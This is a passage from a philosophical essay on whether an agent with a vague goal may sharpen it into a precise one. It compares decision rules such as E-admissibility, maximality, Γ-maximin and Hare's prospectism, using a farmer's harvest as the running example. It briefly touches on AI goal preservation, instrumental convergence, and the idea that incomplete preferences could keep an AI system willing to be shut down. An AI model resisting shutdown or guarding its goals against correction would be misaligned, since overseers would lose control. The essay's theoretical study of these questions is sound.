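Maximin, the rule that always picks the option with the best worst case, recommends itself just as expected utility does. Across all menus, the worst result of following maximin is at least as good as the worst result of following any other rule, because maximin's worst result comes from some menu, and no option on that menu has a better worst case. But a rule that recommends itself can still give terrible advice. Maximin recommends taking £1 over a gamble with a 99% chance of £10 trillion and a 1% chance of 99p.

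### Agents that aim for a range

Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* describes agents that have a utility function but don't want to maximise it. Such an agent tries to keep its expected utility within a range, to avoid the extreme plans a maximiser might adopt. Suppose three actions have utilities of 0, 5 and 10. Chance will remove one of them, and the agent must choose between the other two. It wants its expected utility, judged before the removal, to be between 4 and 6.

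A successor that maximised utility would choose 5 from the pair 0 and 5, and 10 from either of the other pairs. Its average would be about 8.33, which is too high. There are eight ways to fix in advance which action to take from each pair, and only two give an average within the range. One chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. The other reverses all three choices. Both average exactly 5, but their choices are cyclic, so a utility maximiser would follow either only if it was indifferent between all three actions.

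This agent doesn't need to change itself. It can wait to see which pair remains, choose 5 if it is available, and otherwise pick at random between 0 and 10. But if the utilities are 0, 4 and 11, waiting can leave it with 0 and 4, and then its expected utility can't exceed 4. Armstrong concludes that it would want to modify itself beforehand. It could, for example, commit to one of the circular policies, which still average 5 over the three pairs.

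The proof of self-endorsement fails at the averaging step, as it did for the investor. A choice that keeps expected utility within the range on each menu need not be part of the best plan for all the menus together. An agent that only wants to reach a minimum, however, can accept a successor that maximises, because more expected utility never takes the agent below the minimum.

### The timing problem

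In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenge the idea that a rational agent must preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. Omohundro's argument relies on means-rationality, but they argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

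Imagine that the farmer needs two days to sow her field, and will lose all interest in farming overnight unless she writes herself a reminder. She sows half the field, writes no reminder, and never sows the rest. She worked towards her goal on the first day, and no longer had it on the second, when she did nothing. Her conduct fits a common view of means-rationality, on which a person must not intend an end while refusing a means that she believes necessary, but can comply by either adopting the means or giving up the end.

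Critics of the paper made the obvious reply in discussion that her mistake happens on the first day, when she decides not to write the reminder. She still wants the field sown, and she knows that it won't be without the reminder. Southan and colleagues respond that means-rationality doesn't forbid setting oneself up to fail at a goal that one will no longer have when the failure comes. The critics answer that neglecting a necessary means is irrational no matter when the failure comes. They seem to be right. If the farmer plants an orchard that will bear fruit only after her death, she won't have any goals when the trees succeed or fail, but planting them in poisoned soil would still be a mistake.

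Other critics said that the argument fits only agents that don't plan ahead, or that judge each future moment by the goal they will have then. Southan replied that the paper is about which changes of goal would be irrational, not about what any agent will do, and that it allows that keeping a goal is usually a good way to achieve it. Some critics also doubted that an aim an agent would give up so readily counts as a goal.

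Self-endorsement is compatible with the timing argument. It means only that, by u, the results of keeping u are at least as good as the results of adopting v. The dispute is over whether this ranking gives the agent a reason. Under expected utility theory, it does, since the agent chooses its successor now and should choose by the function it has now. If Southan and colleagues were right, sharpening would be no less acceptable, because giving up a goal would break no rule of means-rationality. But the case against replacement would be weaker, because the farmer could adopt the grain-only goal without being instrumentally irrational, even if every admissible function ranked that successor below its own.

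### Conditions for self-endorsement

The arguments for sharpening a vague goal and against replacing it rely on the following conditions for each admissible function u:

- The function scores outcomes and gives no value to having a particular goal.
- The successor's goal affects the world only through its choices. Nobody predicts, rewards or punishes the goal itself, and the probability of each menu is the same for every successor.
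- Every menu has a best option by u, and the successor that maximises u can find it and carry it out.
- The function gives fixed scores to dated outcomes, and the agent scores what each successor would really do by the functions it has now.
- The value of an uncertain option is its expected utility, and the agent, its successors and all the admissible functions use the same probabilities.
- For u to rank its own successor strictly above another, there must be a positive probability of a menu from which the other would pick something that u ranks below the best option.

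These conditions establish how u ranks the successors. To conclude anything about what the agent should do, we must also assume that its present goal gives it reasons about times when it may no longer have that goal.

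## From self-endorsement to permission

Even when all these conditions hold, self-endorsement shows only that one admissible function ranks the successor at 30° first. The function at 60° ranks it last among the sharpenings, and nothing in the farmer's goal favours one function over the other. Concluding that she may become that successor requires a decision rule, which turns conflicting rankings into a verdict on each option.

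### Three rules for conflicting rankings

Most work on such rules concerns vague beliefs. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares several rules for someone who knows what she wants but can't put an exact probability on a coin landing heads. A set of probability functions represents her beliefs, and each function gives every option an expected utility. The farmer's probabilities are fixed and her utilities vary, but each of her utility functions also gives every option an expected utility, so the same rules apply.

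Let S be the set of successors she could choose, and let w(s) be the expected utility of successor s according to the function w. E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi championed, keeps s if and only if

there is a w in U such that w(s) ≥ w(t) for every t in S.

Maximality, which Amartya Sen defended in ethics and Peter Walley in the theory of imprecise probability, keeps s if and only if

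there is no t in S such that w(t) > w(s) for every w in U.

Γ-maximin looks only at each option's worst score. It keeps s if and only if

min w(s) ≥ min w(t) for every t in S, where each minimum is taken over all w in U.

E-admissibility requires a single function that ranks s at least as high as all its rivals. Maximality requires only that, for each rival, some function ranks s at least as high as that rival. The function can differ from rival to rival, so maximality permits every option that E-admissibility permits and sometimes more.

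Neither of these two rules ever rejects sharpening to an admissible function u. Write s_u for the successor that maximises u:

- *E-admissibility:* by self-endorsement, u(s_u) ≥ u(t) for every t in S, so u is the function that the rule requires.
- *Maximality:* to exclude s_u, some t would have to score higher on every function in U, including u, and self-endorsement rules that out.

This proof requires self-endorsement, but it doesn't depend on the shape of the farmer's plot or the number of admissible functions. When self-endorsement fails for every admissible function, as with the neighbour's gift for a fruit-only goal, both rules reject every sharpening.

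Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* uses a stricter test, under which ties matter. It also excludes an option if some rival scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. Suppose the only possible harvests are 5 tonnes of each crop, or 6.73 tonnes of grain and 4 of fruit. Both score 6.83 on the function at 60°, so a successor at 60° might grow either. The second harvest scores higher on every other admissible function. If the successor at 60° would grow the first, the stricter test excludes that successor. The farmer could avoid this by having her successor break ties in favour of the harvest that scores higher on the other functions. The problem can't arise on the full plot, because each function has only one best harvest there.

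### What the worst case selects

Γ-maximin, by contrast, allows the farmer to sharpen only to 45°, the option with the highest worst score. A sharpening scores worst at whichever end of the range is further from it. The worst score is 8.66 for the successor at 30°, 9.40 for the one at 40°, and 9.66 for the one at 45°, and it falls again beyond 45°. The rule rejects even 44°, whose worst score is 9.61. Self-endorsement doesn't make the other sharpenings permissible, because Γ-maximin ignores whether an option ranks first on some function.

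This verdict also depends on how we scale each function. We made the squares of its weights add up to 1, but other scalings are just as natural. If we measure value in tonnes of grain, the function at angle θ becomes x + y tan θ. The function at 30° then gives every harvest its lowest score, because it gives fruit the least weight, so Γ-maximin ranks harvests by that function alone. If we measure value in tonnes of fruit, Γ-maximin uses the function at 60° instead.

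| Scale | Worst score at 30° | Worst score at 45° | Worst score at 60° | Γ-maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weights add up to 1 | 8.66 | 9.66 | 8.66 | 45° |
| Tonnes of grain | 11.55 | 11.15 | 10.00 | 30° |
| Tonnes of fruit | 10.00 | 11.15 | 11.55 | 60° |

The farmer has the same goal in every row. E-admissibility and maximality give the same verdicts on all three scales because they never compare one function's scores with another's. To apply Γ-maximin to a vague goal, the farmer would need a further fact about how a unit on one function compares with a unit on another, and "a good harvest" doesn't seem to supply one. This difficulty doesn't arise with vague beliefs, because one utility function supplies the scale for all the probabilities.

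Bradley suggests another cautious rule, which minimises the largest regret. It also selects 45° on the first scale, but it selects about 47° on the grain scale. Its choice therefore still depends on the scale, though less than Γ-maximin's does.

Γ-maximin has problems even where the scale is fixed. In one of Bradley's examples, someone knows nothing about a coin's bias. Bet c pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, while bet d pays £2 on heads and £8 on tails. The rule picks d, whose worst expected value is £2. Now suppose her choice counts only if a fair die lands odd. If it lands even, she gets £6 on tails and nothing on heads, whichever bet she chose. The worst expected values become £3 for c and £1 for d, so the rule now picks c. This violates independence, as the risk-averse investor's preferences did.

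### Choosing between E-admissibility and maximality

Every sharpening passes both of the other rules, so the case for sharpening doesn't require choosing between them. The two rules disagree about other options, though, and will matter again when the option is a goal from outside the admissible set.

Suppose the farmer can only sharpen to 30°, sharpen to 60°, or become a careless successor at 45° that loses 5% of its harvest, leaving 6.72 tonnes of each crop.

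| Function that scores | Successor at 30° | Careless successor at 45° | Successor at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 10.00 | 9.18 | 8.66 |
| 45° | 9.66 | 9.50 | 9.66 |
| 60° | 8.66 | 9.18 | 10.00 |

No admissible function ranks the careless successor first, so E-admissibility rejects it. Maximality permits it, because the function at 60° ranks it above the successor at 30°, and the function at 30° ranks it above the successor at 60°. Γ-maximin picks it, because its worst score, 9.18, is the highest among the options.

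Troffaes offers an argument for E-admissibility that applies to this case. The farmer could toss a coin to choose between 30° and 60°. Her expected harvest would be 6.83 tonnes of each crop, so the coin toss beats the careless successor on every function. No such mixture can beat an E-admissible option on every function, because some function ranks that option first, and therefore at least as high as any average of its rivals. Once the menu includes every mixture, maximality also rejects the careless successor and always agrees with E-admissibility.

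Bradley prefers maximality. He sees no reason to reject an option because a mixture would beat it if the farmer isn't choosing among mixtures. He also objects that E-admissibility can accept an option in each of two menus but reject it when the menus are combined. The careless successor passes against 30° alone and against 60° alone, but fails against both together. Similarly, a diner might accept steak when the only alternative is fish or chicken, but refuse it when all three are on the menu.

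A dessert example in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* suggests why the diner might have a point. Someone cares about taste and health. Apple pie is the tastiest dessert and blueberries are the healthiest, while a cantaloupe cake is only slightly healthier than the pie and only slightly tastier than the blueberries. Perhaps no acceptable way of weighing taste against health ranks the cake first. In that case, she would turn the cake down however she settled her priorities. That seems a good reason for an agent who is about to settle her priorities to avoid it, so E-admissibility looks like the better test for the farmer.

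### Hare's rule and the two boxes

The philosopher Caspar Hare's rule, which he calls prospectism, comes closest to the missing premise. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, discusses agents who lack a preference between two things and still lack one after a small improvement to either, as the farmer does when someone adds 100 kg of fruit to one of her harvests. Prospectism uses coherent completions, which are ways of filling the gaps in an agent's preferences while keeping all the preferences she already has. According to Bales, Cohen and Handfield's *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, the rule makes an action permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility on some coherent completion.

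Applied to the farmer's range, Hare's rule is E-admissibility with an explicit permission attached. The two rules can give different results if the admissible set has gaps. Suppose that only 30° and 60° were acceptable versions of her goal. The function at 45° would still agree with every preference those two share, so it would count as a coherent completion. Hare's rule would therefore let her adopt it, but E-admissibility would not, because neither of the two admissible functions ranks the successor at 45° first.

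Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents Hare's main test case with two holidays. You have no preference between a skiing trip and a beach trip, and you still have none if $20 is added to either. A fair coin has decided which trip's voucher went into which of two closed boxes, and the larger box also contains $20.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Skiing + $20 | Beach + $20 |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

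Every utility function that fits your preferences gives the larger box a higher expected utility. Each box offers an even chance of each trip, so the trips contribute the same amount to both expected utilities, and only the extra $20 in the larger box makes a difference. Hare's rule therefore forbids taking the regular box.

Bales and colleagues disagree. They argue for a principle they call Competitiveness, which says that an option is permissible if, in every possible state of the world, its result is no worse than that of any alternative. You know before you choose that, however the coin landed, you have no preference between what the two boxes contain, so you may take either. Hare also found this reasoning attractive and developed a second rule that allows either box, though he leans towards prospectism.

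Doody shows that reconciling the two sides requires giving something up. Without the $20, the boxes offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, which suggests that you should be indifferent between them. The larger box is certainly better with the $20 than without it. If you should therefore prefer it with the money, and should be indifferent between the larger box without the money and the regular box, then you should prefer the larger box with the money to the regular box. But this contradicts the principle that nobody has to prefer an option that can't turn out better. A theory that allows gaps in preferences must reject one of these steps.

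Hare argues that the $20 is a reason to take the larger box and that you know of no reason to take the regular one. Bales and colleagues reply that reasons can't always be counted item by item. Suppose a charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for formal clothes and which gets one for casual clothes. It adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to each. You would love to get the suit with the casual voucher, and only the left-hand box can contain both. Counted item by item, the boxes offer the same chances except for the dollar, which seems to favour the right-hand box, yet you should clearly take the left. This is a good reply to Hare's argument about reasons, but it doesn't refute his rule, which scores whole outcomes and so can reflect how well the suit goes with the voucher. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also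 sides with Hare, arguing that we should compare gambles by their chances of better and worse outcomes even when some outcomes aren't comparable.

The dispute matters less for the farmer than it might seem. Each sharpening comes first on some function, while the regular box comes first on none. If the results of her successor's choices are certain, Competitiveness also permits every sharpening. By self-endorsement, no alternative is better on every admissible function than what the successor at 30° picks, so by the farmer's own goal the result is never worse than what another successor would have produced.

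Bales and colleagues also suggest a stronger principle, which could exclude some sharpenings when results are uncertain. It requires an agent to choose an option that is never worse than any alternative if some options meet that condition and others don't. Suppose the farmer's successor will have to choose between two contracts that pay in crops. The steady contract pays 8.66 tonnes of grain and 5.1 of fruit. The other pays 8.66 of grain and 5 of fruit in a wet year, and 5 of grain and 8.66 of fruit in a dry year, with wet and dry years equally likely. The function at 60° scores the steady contract 8.75 and the other 9.33, so the successor at 60° takes the other. But the steady contract is better in a wet year and no worse in a dry one according to the farmer's vague goal. The stronger principle would therefore forbid sharpening to 60°.

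Bales and colleagues don't rely on this principle, and *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* rejects it, even though the paper also criticises Hare's rule. It proposes that an agent has good reason to take an option that is never worse and sometimes better, and that doing so isn't irrational. The farmer could have that permission and still be free to sharpen to 60°.

### Options that survive and options that are permissible

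Hare's rule permits an option if some completion ranks it first and forbids it otherwise. The farmer needs the permission, and Bradley doubts that any rule of this kind can supply it.

He compares such rules to a vegetarian's rule for menus, which excludes every dish with meat but doesn't recommend every dish that remains. Similarly, passing E-admissibility or maximality might be necessary but not sufficient for a reasonable choice. Levi treated E-admissibility as only a first step, after which an agent should use the worst case to break ties among the E-admissible options. Under that two-step rule, the successor at 30° passes the first test but fails the second, which leaves only 45° on the original scale.

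Levi's combination has its own flaw, as another of Bradley's examples shows. Suppose someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias can choose between a bet that pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and £3 for certain. The two-step rule picks the £3. If we add a bet that loses £1 on heads and wins £8 on tails, then one of the two bets has a higher expected value than the £3 whatever the probability of heads, so the rule eliminates the £3. It then picks the £10 bet, which has the better worst case of the two. Adding the new bet therefore reverses the choice between the original options, even though the rule doesn't pick the new bet.

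Bradley's main reason for reading the rules weakly is that they permit some options that look foolish. Suppose one bet pays £1 if the next toss of the coin lands heads, and another pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a penny whatever happens. If the coin is certain to land tails, or certain to land heads, the second bet is better by a penny. It therefore passes both E-admissibility and maximality, although the first bet is far better across most of the range of possible biases.

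The farmer faces a similar choice at the edge of her range. All admissible functions above 30.5° rank the successor at 31° above the one at 30°. The function at 30° ranks its own successor higher, but only by the value of 1.8 kg of grain, whereas the function at 60° ranks the successor at 31° higher by the value of 172 kg. If Bradley's second bet shouldn't count as a reasonable choice, perhaps sharpening to 30° shouldn't either.

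This worry seems to be more about which functions belong in the admissible set than about the rule. The second bet looks foolish partly because nobody thinks an ordinary coin is certain to land one way, whereas the function at 30° is in the set because it is an acceptable way of spelling out "a good harvest". If valuing a tonne of grain at 1.73 tonnes of fruit is a doubtful reading of her goal, she should doubt whether that function is admissible. If the reading is acceptable, even a small lead on that function counts.

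The philosopher Sarah Moss defends a more permissive account of vague beliefs, on which an agent with a vague belief decides what to do by identifying with one precise version of it. There is no general rule for choosing the version, and she may identify with different ones at different times. If the same is true of goals, the farmer doesn't need further permission to sharpen her goal to 30°. She would be settling permanently on a version of it that she could already act on today.

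Permission also asks for less than the strongest endorsement that Bradley considers, on which all the options a rule keeps are equally good. The successors at 30° and 45° aren't equally good according to the farmer's goal, but she can still be free to choose either. (Someone might hold instead that it is indeterminate whether she may choose 30°, because only some admissible functions put it first.)

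A puzzle by Adam Elga raises a different doubt about permissive rules. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, describes an agent who puts the probability of some claim anywhere between 10% and 80%. She will be offered two bets in turn. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees her $5. Some probabilities in her range make the first bet unfavorable and others make the second unfavorable, so E-admissibility lets her refuse each bet when it is offered, and she may end up with nothing. Sud points out that being permitted to refuse each bet doesn't by itself mean she is permitted to refuse both.

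The puzzle arises only for an agent who stays vague through a series of choices. Sharpening is a single choice, and an agent who kept to any one probability in the range would accept at least one of the bets. Sud also quotes Cian Dorr's complaint that if a rule makes a vague agent always act on the same member of her set, nothing distinguishes her from a precise agent. But a farmer who wants to sharpen her goal is trying to become a precise agent.

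### Which sharpenings each rule allows

Assume that the farmer's successor will face the full plot and that self-endorsement holds. The rules then give these verdicts on the sharpenings from 30° to 60°:

| Rule | Sharpenings it keeps | Does the verdict depend on the scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Hare's rule | All, and it permits them | No |
| E-admissibility | All | No |
| Maximality | All | No |
| Γ-maximin | One: 45° on the original scale | Yes |
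| Levi's two-step rule | One: 45° on the original scale | Yes |

Under Hare's rule, then, the farmer may sharpen her goal to any admissible function. The same is true under E-admissibility or maximality if every option that passes is permissible. If E-admissibility and maximality only identify options to reject, they support the weaker claim that her goal gives her no ground for rejecting any of the sharpenings. Under Γ-maximin and Levi's full rule, both claims are false for every sharpening but one. But these rules can't single out that sharpening without a common scale for all the admissible functions, so a farmer whose goal provides no such scale can't use them to rule out 30° or 60°.

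## Whether staying vague is also permitted

Every sharpening passes E-admissibility and maximality, but the farmer could also leave her goal as it is. If that option fails the same rules, the argument shows that she must sharpen her goal, not just that she may. That would be a surprisingly strong requirement to derive from such a vague goal.

### What arbitrary picking costs

A successor that stays vague must still plant something. On the full plot, E-admissibility keeps every harvest on the edge of the circle between 30° and 60°. Suppose the successor picks one of these angles at random, all equally likely, and grows the harvest at that angle. Its expected score on the function at angle θ is the average of 10 cos(θ − φ) over every φ from 30° to 60°, which comes to

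9.886 cos(θ − 45°).

The successor at 45° scores 10 cos(θ − 45°). Arbitrary picking therefore scores about 1.1% less than sharpening to 45° on every admissible function.

| Function that scores | Arbitrary picking | Successor at 30° | Successor at 45° | Successor at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 9.55 | 10.00 | 9.66 | 8.66 |
| 45° | 9.89 | 9.66 | 10.00 | 9.66 |
| 60° | 9.55 | 8.66 | 9.66 | 10.00 |

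The random successor does worse because the edge of the plot is curved. It grows 6.99 tonnes of each crop on average, while the successor at 45° grows 7.07. Changing the probabilities wouldn't help, because an average of different points on the edge always lies inside the circle, so some sharpening in the same direction yields more of both crops.

E-admissibility rules out arbitrary picking because each function ranks its own sharpening higher. Maximality also rules it out, because the successor at 45° scores higher than it on every function.

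Pettigrew's *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* (2022) contains a close parallel about vague beliefs. Someone gives one of two possible states an imprecise probability of 30% to 40%. She will face three options with whole-number payoffs in each state, and every combination of payoffs is equally likely. According to every probability in her range, she has lower expected utility if she picks at random among the options that E-admissibility permits than if she uses 35%. The same is true for maximality.

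### Strategies that fit one function

Pettigrew and colleagues prove more general results of this kind. Their agent has a set of probability functions instead of utility functions, but the results also apply to the farmer, whose weights can be treated as probabilities. As before, the agent must choose a picking strategy without knowing which decision problem she will face. We say a strategy fits a function if it is certain to pick an option that the function ranks at least as high as any other on the menu.

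By Proposition 3.4, E-admissibility permits every strategy that fits a function in her set, provided her views allow her to combine that function with some probabilities for the decision problems while treating the problem she faces as no evidence about the world. If every function in the set meets this condition, any option that E-admissibility permits in a single problem also belongs to some strategy that it permits overall. By Proposition 3.7, maximality also permits the strategies that fit one function.

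Proposition 3.5 is the restrictive result. Suppose all her probability functions treat the decision problem as no evidence about the world. Then E-admissibility keeps only the strategies that fit a single function in the set. It rejects a strategy that relies on one function in some problems and another function in others, unless some third function happens to fit all the choices. (Proposition 3.9 covers the case where the problem is evidence, by having each function update on it first.)

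The agent must therefore coordinate choices between problems even if she will face only one of them. Pettigrew and colleagues illustrate this with two problems. In the first, she can take £10 for certain or a bet that pays £20 if some claim is false. In the second, she can take £10 or a bet that pays £20 if the claim is true. Suppose her set contains just two probabilities for the claim, 60% and 40%, and she thinks each problem equally likely. The expected payoffs of her four strategies are:

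| Strategy | Claim 60% likely | Claim 40% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Take £10 in both problems | £10 | £10 |
| Bet in both problems | £10 | £10 |
| £10 in the first, bet in the second | £11 | £9 |
| Bet in the first, £10 in the second | £9 | £11 |

All four choices are permissible when she considers each problem separately. But under E-admissibility, the first two strategies are not permissible, because neither is best on either probability. Nor is tossing a coin in each problem, which is worth £10 on both. Maximality permits all of these, because no single strategy is worth more than £10 on both probabilities.

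The argument seems to prove too much here. Under E-admissibility, the agent may not toss a coin, even though no option is better on both of her functions. Pettigrew and colleagues accept that one might doubt that there is any value in coordinating choices she will never make together. But they deny that E-admissibility undermines itself, because it permits some of the strategies that follow its advice.

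The example depends on leaving 50% out of her set. If 50% is included, all four strategies are worth £10 on that function, so E-admissibility permits them all. But if the certain payment is £11, the conflict returns even when the set includes every probability from 40% to 60%. Each bet is still permissible on its own, because it is worth £12 at one end of the range. But now both rules reject betting in both problems, because on every function that strategy is worth £10 on average, while taking the certain payment in both is worth £11.

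Proposition 4.7 concerns an agent who picks at random, giving every permitted option some chance. E-admissibility rejects this way of choosing if strategies that fit a single function are available to her and, for each function in her set, there is a positive probability that she faces a problem where the rule permits an option that the function ranks below the best.

A different plot shows why the first condition matters. Suppose the limit on the harvest is x + y ≤ 10, so that each extra tonne of grain means one tonne less fruit. The function at 45° then scores every harvest on the limit 7.07. By that function, picking among them at random is as good as choosing any one of them, so E-admissibility permits it. No function ties harvests in this way on the farmer's original plot, where each function has just one best harvest.

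Proposition 4.10 gives the stronger conditions that maximality needs. The agent must have precise probabilities for the problems she might face, and every probability function, whether or not it is in her set, must assign probability 1 to her facing a problem with only one best option. Then every strategy that maximality permits fits some single function. The proof uses a version of a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald. If a strategy fits no single function, another strategy that does fit one has a higher average payoff in every state of the world. For the farmer, this means more grain and more fruit on average. By Proposition 4.17, maximality also rules out random picking under these conditions, provided that each function gives some chance that she will be permitted an option it ranks below the best.

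Precise probabilities alone aren't enough. If the agent is 90% sure that she will face the first of the two problems with the £11 payment, betting in both is now worth £11.60 when the claim is 40% likely, more than the £11 she could have for certain. None of the other three strategies beats it across the whole range, so it is permitted under maximality.

Pettigrew and colleagues also consider an agent whose picks have no definite chances, and they represent her way of choosing as a set of strategies. They suggest that a function should rank a single strategy above the set if it scores that strategy at least as high as every member and higher than some. Each function then ranks its own strategy above a set of strategies that fit different functions, so E-admissibility rejects the set. Maximality can keep it, because the functions differ on which single strategy is better. This would let the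 farmer's successor stay vague without a plan, but it is hard to see how the farmer would arrange it. A coin with a known bias wouldn't work, and if she learned enough about her successor's habits to predict them with definite probabilities, the case would again be one of random picking.

### Counting only unanimous gains

On every function, arbitrary picking scores lower than the best sharpening, but it often scores higher than a wrong one. On the function at 30°, arbitrary picking scores 9.55 and the successor at 60° scores only 8.66. A cautious farmer might therefore adopt a different rule and change the goal only if doing so raises the score on every admissible function.

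If staying vague means picking at random, the function at 30° gains from sharpening only if the new angle is below about 47.3°, and the function at 60° gains only if it is above about 42.7°. This rule therefore allows sharpening to any angle between about 42.7° and 47.3°, but not to 30° or 60°.

Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) studies an agent that follows a rule like this in its ordinary choices. The paper models the agent as two people who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new topping. John gives mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy utilities of 2, 3 and 1, and David gives them 1, 2 and 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they won't swap mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for pepperoni, because David objects.

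They would do better if each gave up one objection. Suppose half the time they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If they refuse both swaps, John's expected utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they accept both, John gets 2 and David gets 2.5. When the second swap comes up more often than the first, accepting every offer could leave David worse off. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the pair accept the second swap only with a certain probability, set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The agreement then in effect replaces some mushroom with pepperoni.

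They argue that this works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. Such an agent can complete its preferences, perhaps at random, and so make some better outcomes more likely and some worse ones less likely. They offer the argument as a sketch and note that it might fail if the two people disagreed about which offers to expect.

John and David's agreement ranks pepperoni first, then anchovy, then mushroom. Averaging their utilities gives the same ranking, with values of 2.5, 2 and 1.5, though neither of them has that ranking himself. Similarly, the rule lets the farmer move from arbitrary picking only to angles near the middle of her range.

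The veto makes sense for two people sharing a pizza, since each has a claim not to lose out. The farmer's admissible functions aren't people, and it isn't clear why a loss on one of them should block a change. The rule also depends on where she starts. If she had arranged to sharpen to 60°, it would forbid her to switch to arbitrary picking, because the function at 60° would lose 0.45. E-admissibility and maximality give no such advantage to the starting point. The option to sharpen later is a reason to favor staying vague only if she expects to learn something about which angle to choose, and arbitrary picking loses value in every season she waits.

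### Narrowing the goal part of the way

Every function favours sharpening the goal fully to itself, but a function doesn't always favour narrowing the goal to a smaller set that still contains it.

Suppose that only 30°, 45° and 60° are admissible, and that a vague successor picks each with probability 1/3. The function at 30° scores this successor

(10 + 9.66 + 8.66)/3 = 9.44.

If the farmer removes 45° from the set, the successor picks 30° or 60° with equal chances. The function at 30° now scores it

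(10 + 8.66)/2 = 9.33.

The function at 60° also falls from 9.44 to 9.33, and the one at 45° from 9.77 to 9.66. All three functions fall, including the two that remain in the set.

A function's score for a random picker is the average of its scores for the angles picked. Removing an angle raises that average only if the function scored the angle below the average. For the function at 30°, the successor at 45° scores 9.66, which is above the average of 9.44, so removing it lowers the average. Removing 60° instead would raise the 30° function's score to 9.83 but lower the 60° function's score to 9.16.

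Some narrowing benefits every function. If the farmer cuts the continuous range from 30°–60° to 40°–50°, the score for arbitrary picking rises from 9.55 to 9.65 on the functions at both ends, and from 9.89 to 9.99 at 45°. But self-endorsement doesn't guarantee that every narrowing will have this effect, because it applies only to a successor that maximises one function, and a successor with a smaller vague goal still doesn't do that.

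### Making a plan instead

A vague successor can follow a plan instead of picking at random. The farmer could pass on her whole range with a plan to choose, on every menu, what the function at 45° ranks first. The admissible functions score only outcomes, so each gives this successor the same score as one sharpened to 45°. A plan based on 30° or 60° likewise matches the corresponding sharpening. By Proposition 3.4, E-admissibility permits all these plans.

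This is the best reply to the charge that the argument proves too much. The rules reject certain ways of choosing, and a vague goal doesn't commit the farmer to any of them. Pettigrew and colleagues make the same point about beliefs. Their agent must choose as if one of her probability functions were correct, but she can still regard one option as neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as another, which nobody with precise probabilities would do. They leave open how much their position differs from the view that she should have precise probabilities but is often free, given her evidence, to choose which.

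Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes a rule for making and keeping such plans. It builds on strong maximality, a rule for agents with incomplete preferences that Richard Bradley devised in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). (He is not the Bradley who wrote *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*.) Under strong maximality, the agent eliminates any option that is worse than another, then any option it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. Petersen's version applies this to whole plans and also forbids the agent from following a plan if a better one was available earlier.

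The backward-looking test prevents a series of swaps from leaving someone worse off than when she started. Suppose the farmer has a contract for 8.66 tonnes of grain and 5.1 of fruit. A merchant offers to replace it with 5 tonnes of grain and 8.66 of fruit, and will later offer to replace that with 8.66 of grain and 5 of fruit. Her goal leaves both swaps open. If she decided on each swap separately, she might accept both and end up with 100 kg less fruit than in her first contract. Petersen's rule lets her keep the first contract or stop at the second, but it rules out the third, because the first was better and she could have kept it.

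Petersen proves that if an agent knows which choices are coming and follows the rule, it never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have had. The agent's preferences may be incomplete, but they mustn't form a cycle that includes a strict preference. The result extends to uncertain events whose probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen can drop this restriction on probabilities by using a method of reasoning backwards from the last choice.

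The rule doesn't prevent the loss from picking arbitrarily in a single season. Every harvest between 30° and 60° is still permitted, and a successor that picked an angle at random would have the same expected scores as before, 9.55 on the function at 30° and 9.89 on the one at 45°. Keeping that angle for many seasons wouldn't change its expected score per season either. To avoid the loss, the farmer has to choose a plan non-randomly.

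### Does a plan amount to sharpening?

Over several seasons, Petersen's rule is more demanding. Suppose the successor will farm for exactly two seasons and knows it. Growing the harvest at 30° in the first season and the one at 60° in the second yields a total of 13.66 tonnes of each crop. Growing the harvest at 45° twice yields 14.14 tonnes of each, so every admissible function ranks the first plan lower. The same is true of any plan with two different angles, since growing the harvest halfway between them twice would yield more of both crops. The rule therefore permits only plans that use the same angle in both seasons, so the first harvest determines the second.

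This bears on Sarah Moss's suggestion that a vague agent may identify with different precise versions at different times. An agent that did so could do worse by the standard of every version. It also bears on a dispute that followed Petersen's proposal.

Petersen wrote in defence of Elliott Thornley's idea that gaps in an AI system's preferences could make it willing to be shut down. That idea would be undermined if the gaps closed as the system made more choices. In discussion, a critic argued that Petersen's rule closes them at the start, because the agent somehow picks one of many permissible plans and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The critic said that the system's actual behaviour matters for shutdown, not what else it could permissibly have chosen.

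Petersen replied that a choice between two options doesn't reveal a preference between them. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't come to prefer hay. In the same situation tomorrow, it might go for the water. The mule isn't indifferent either, since it might still choose the hay if the bucket of water were slightly larger.

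The two-season example partly supports both sides. Before the first season, nothing in the farmer's goal or in Petersen's rule favours any angle over the others, which is what Petersen means by saying that the gaps remain. But after the first harvest, her vague successor will do exactly what a sharpened one would. If sharpening only means acting on one admissible function, a successor with a plan for every possible menu has sharpened. If it also means ceasing to regard the alternatives as acceptable, that successor hasn't sharpened, even though its harvests are the same as a sharpened successor's.

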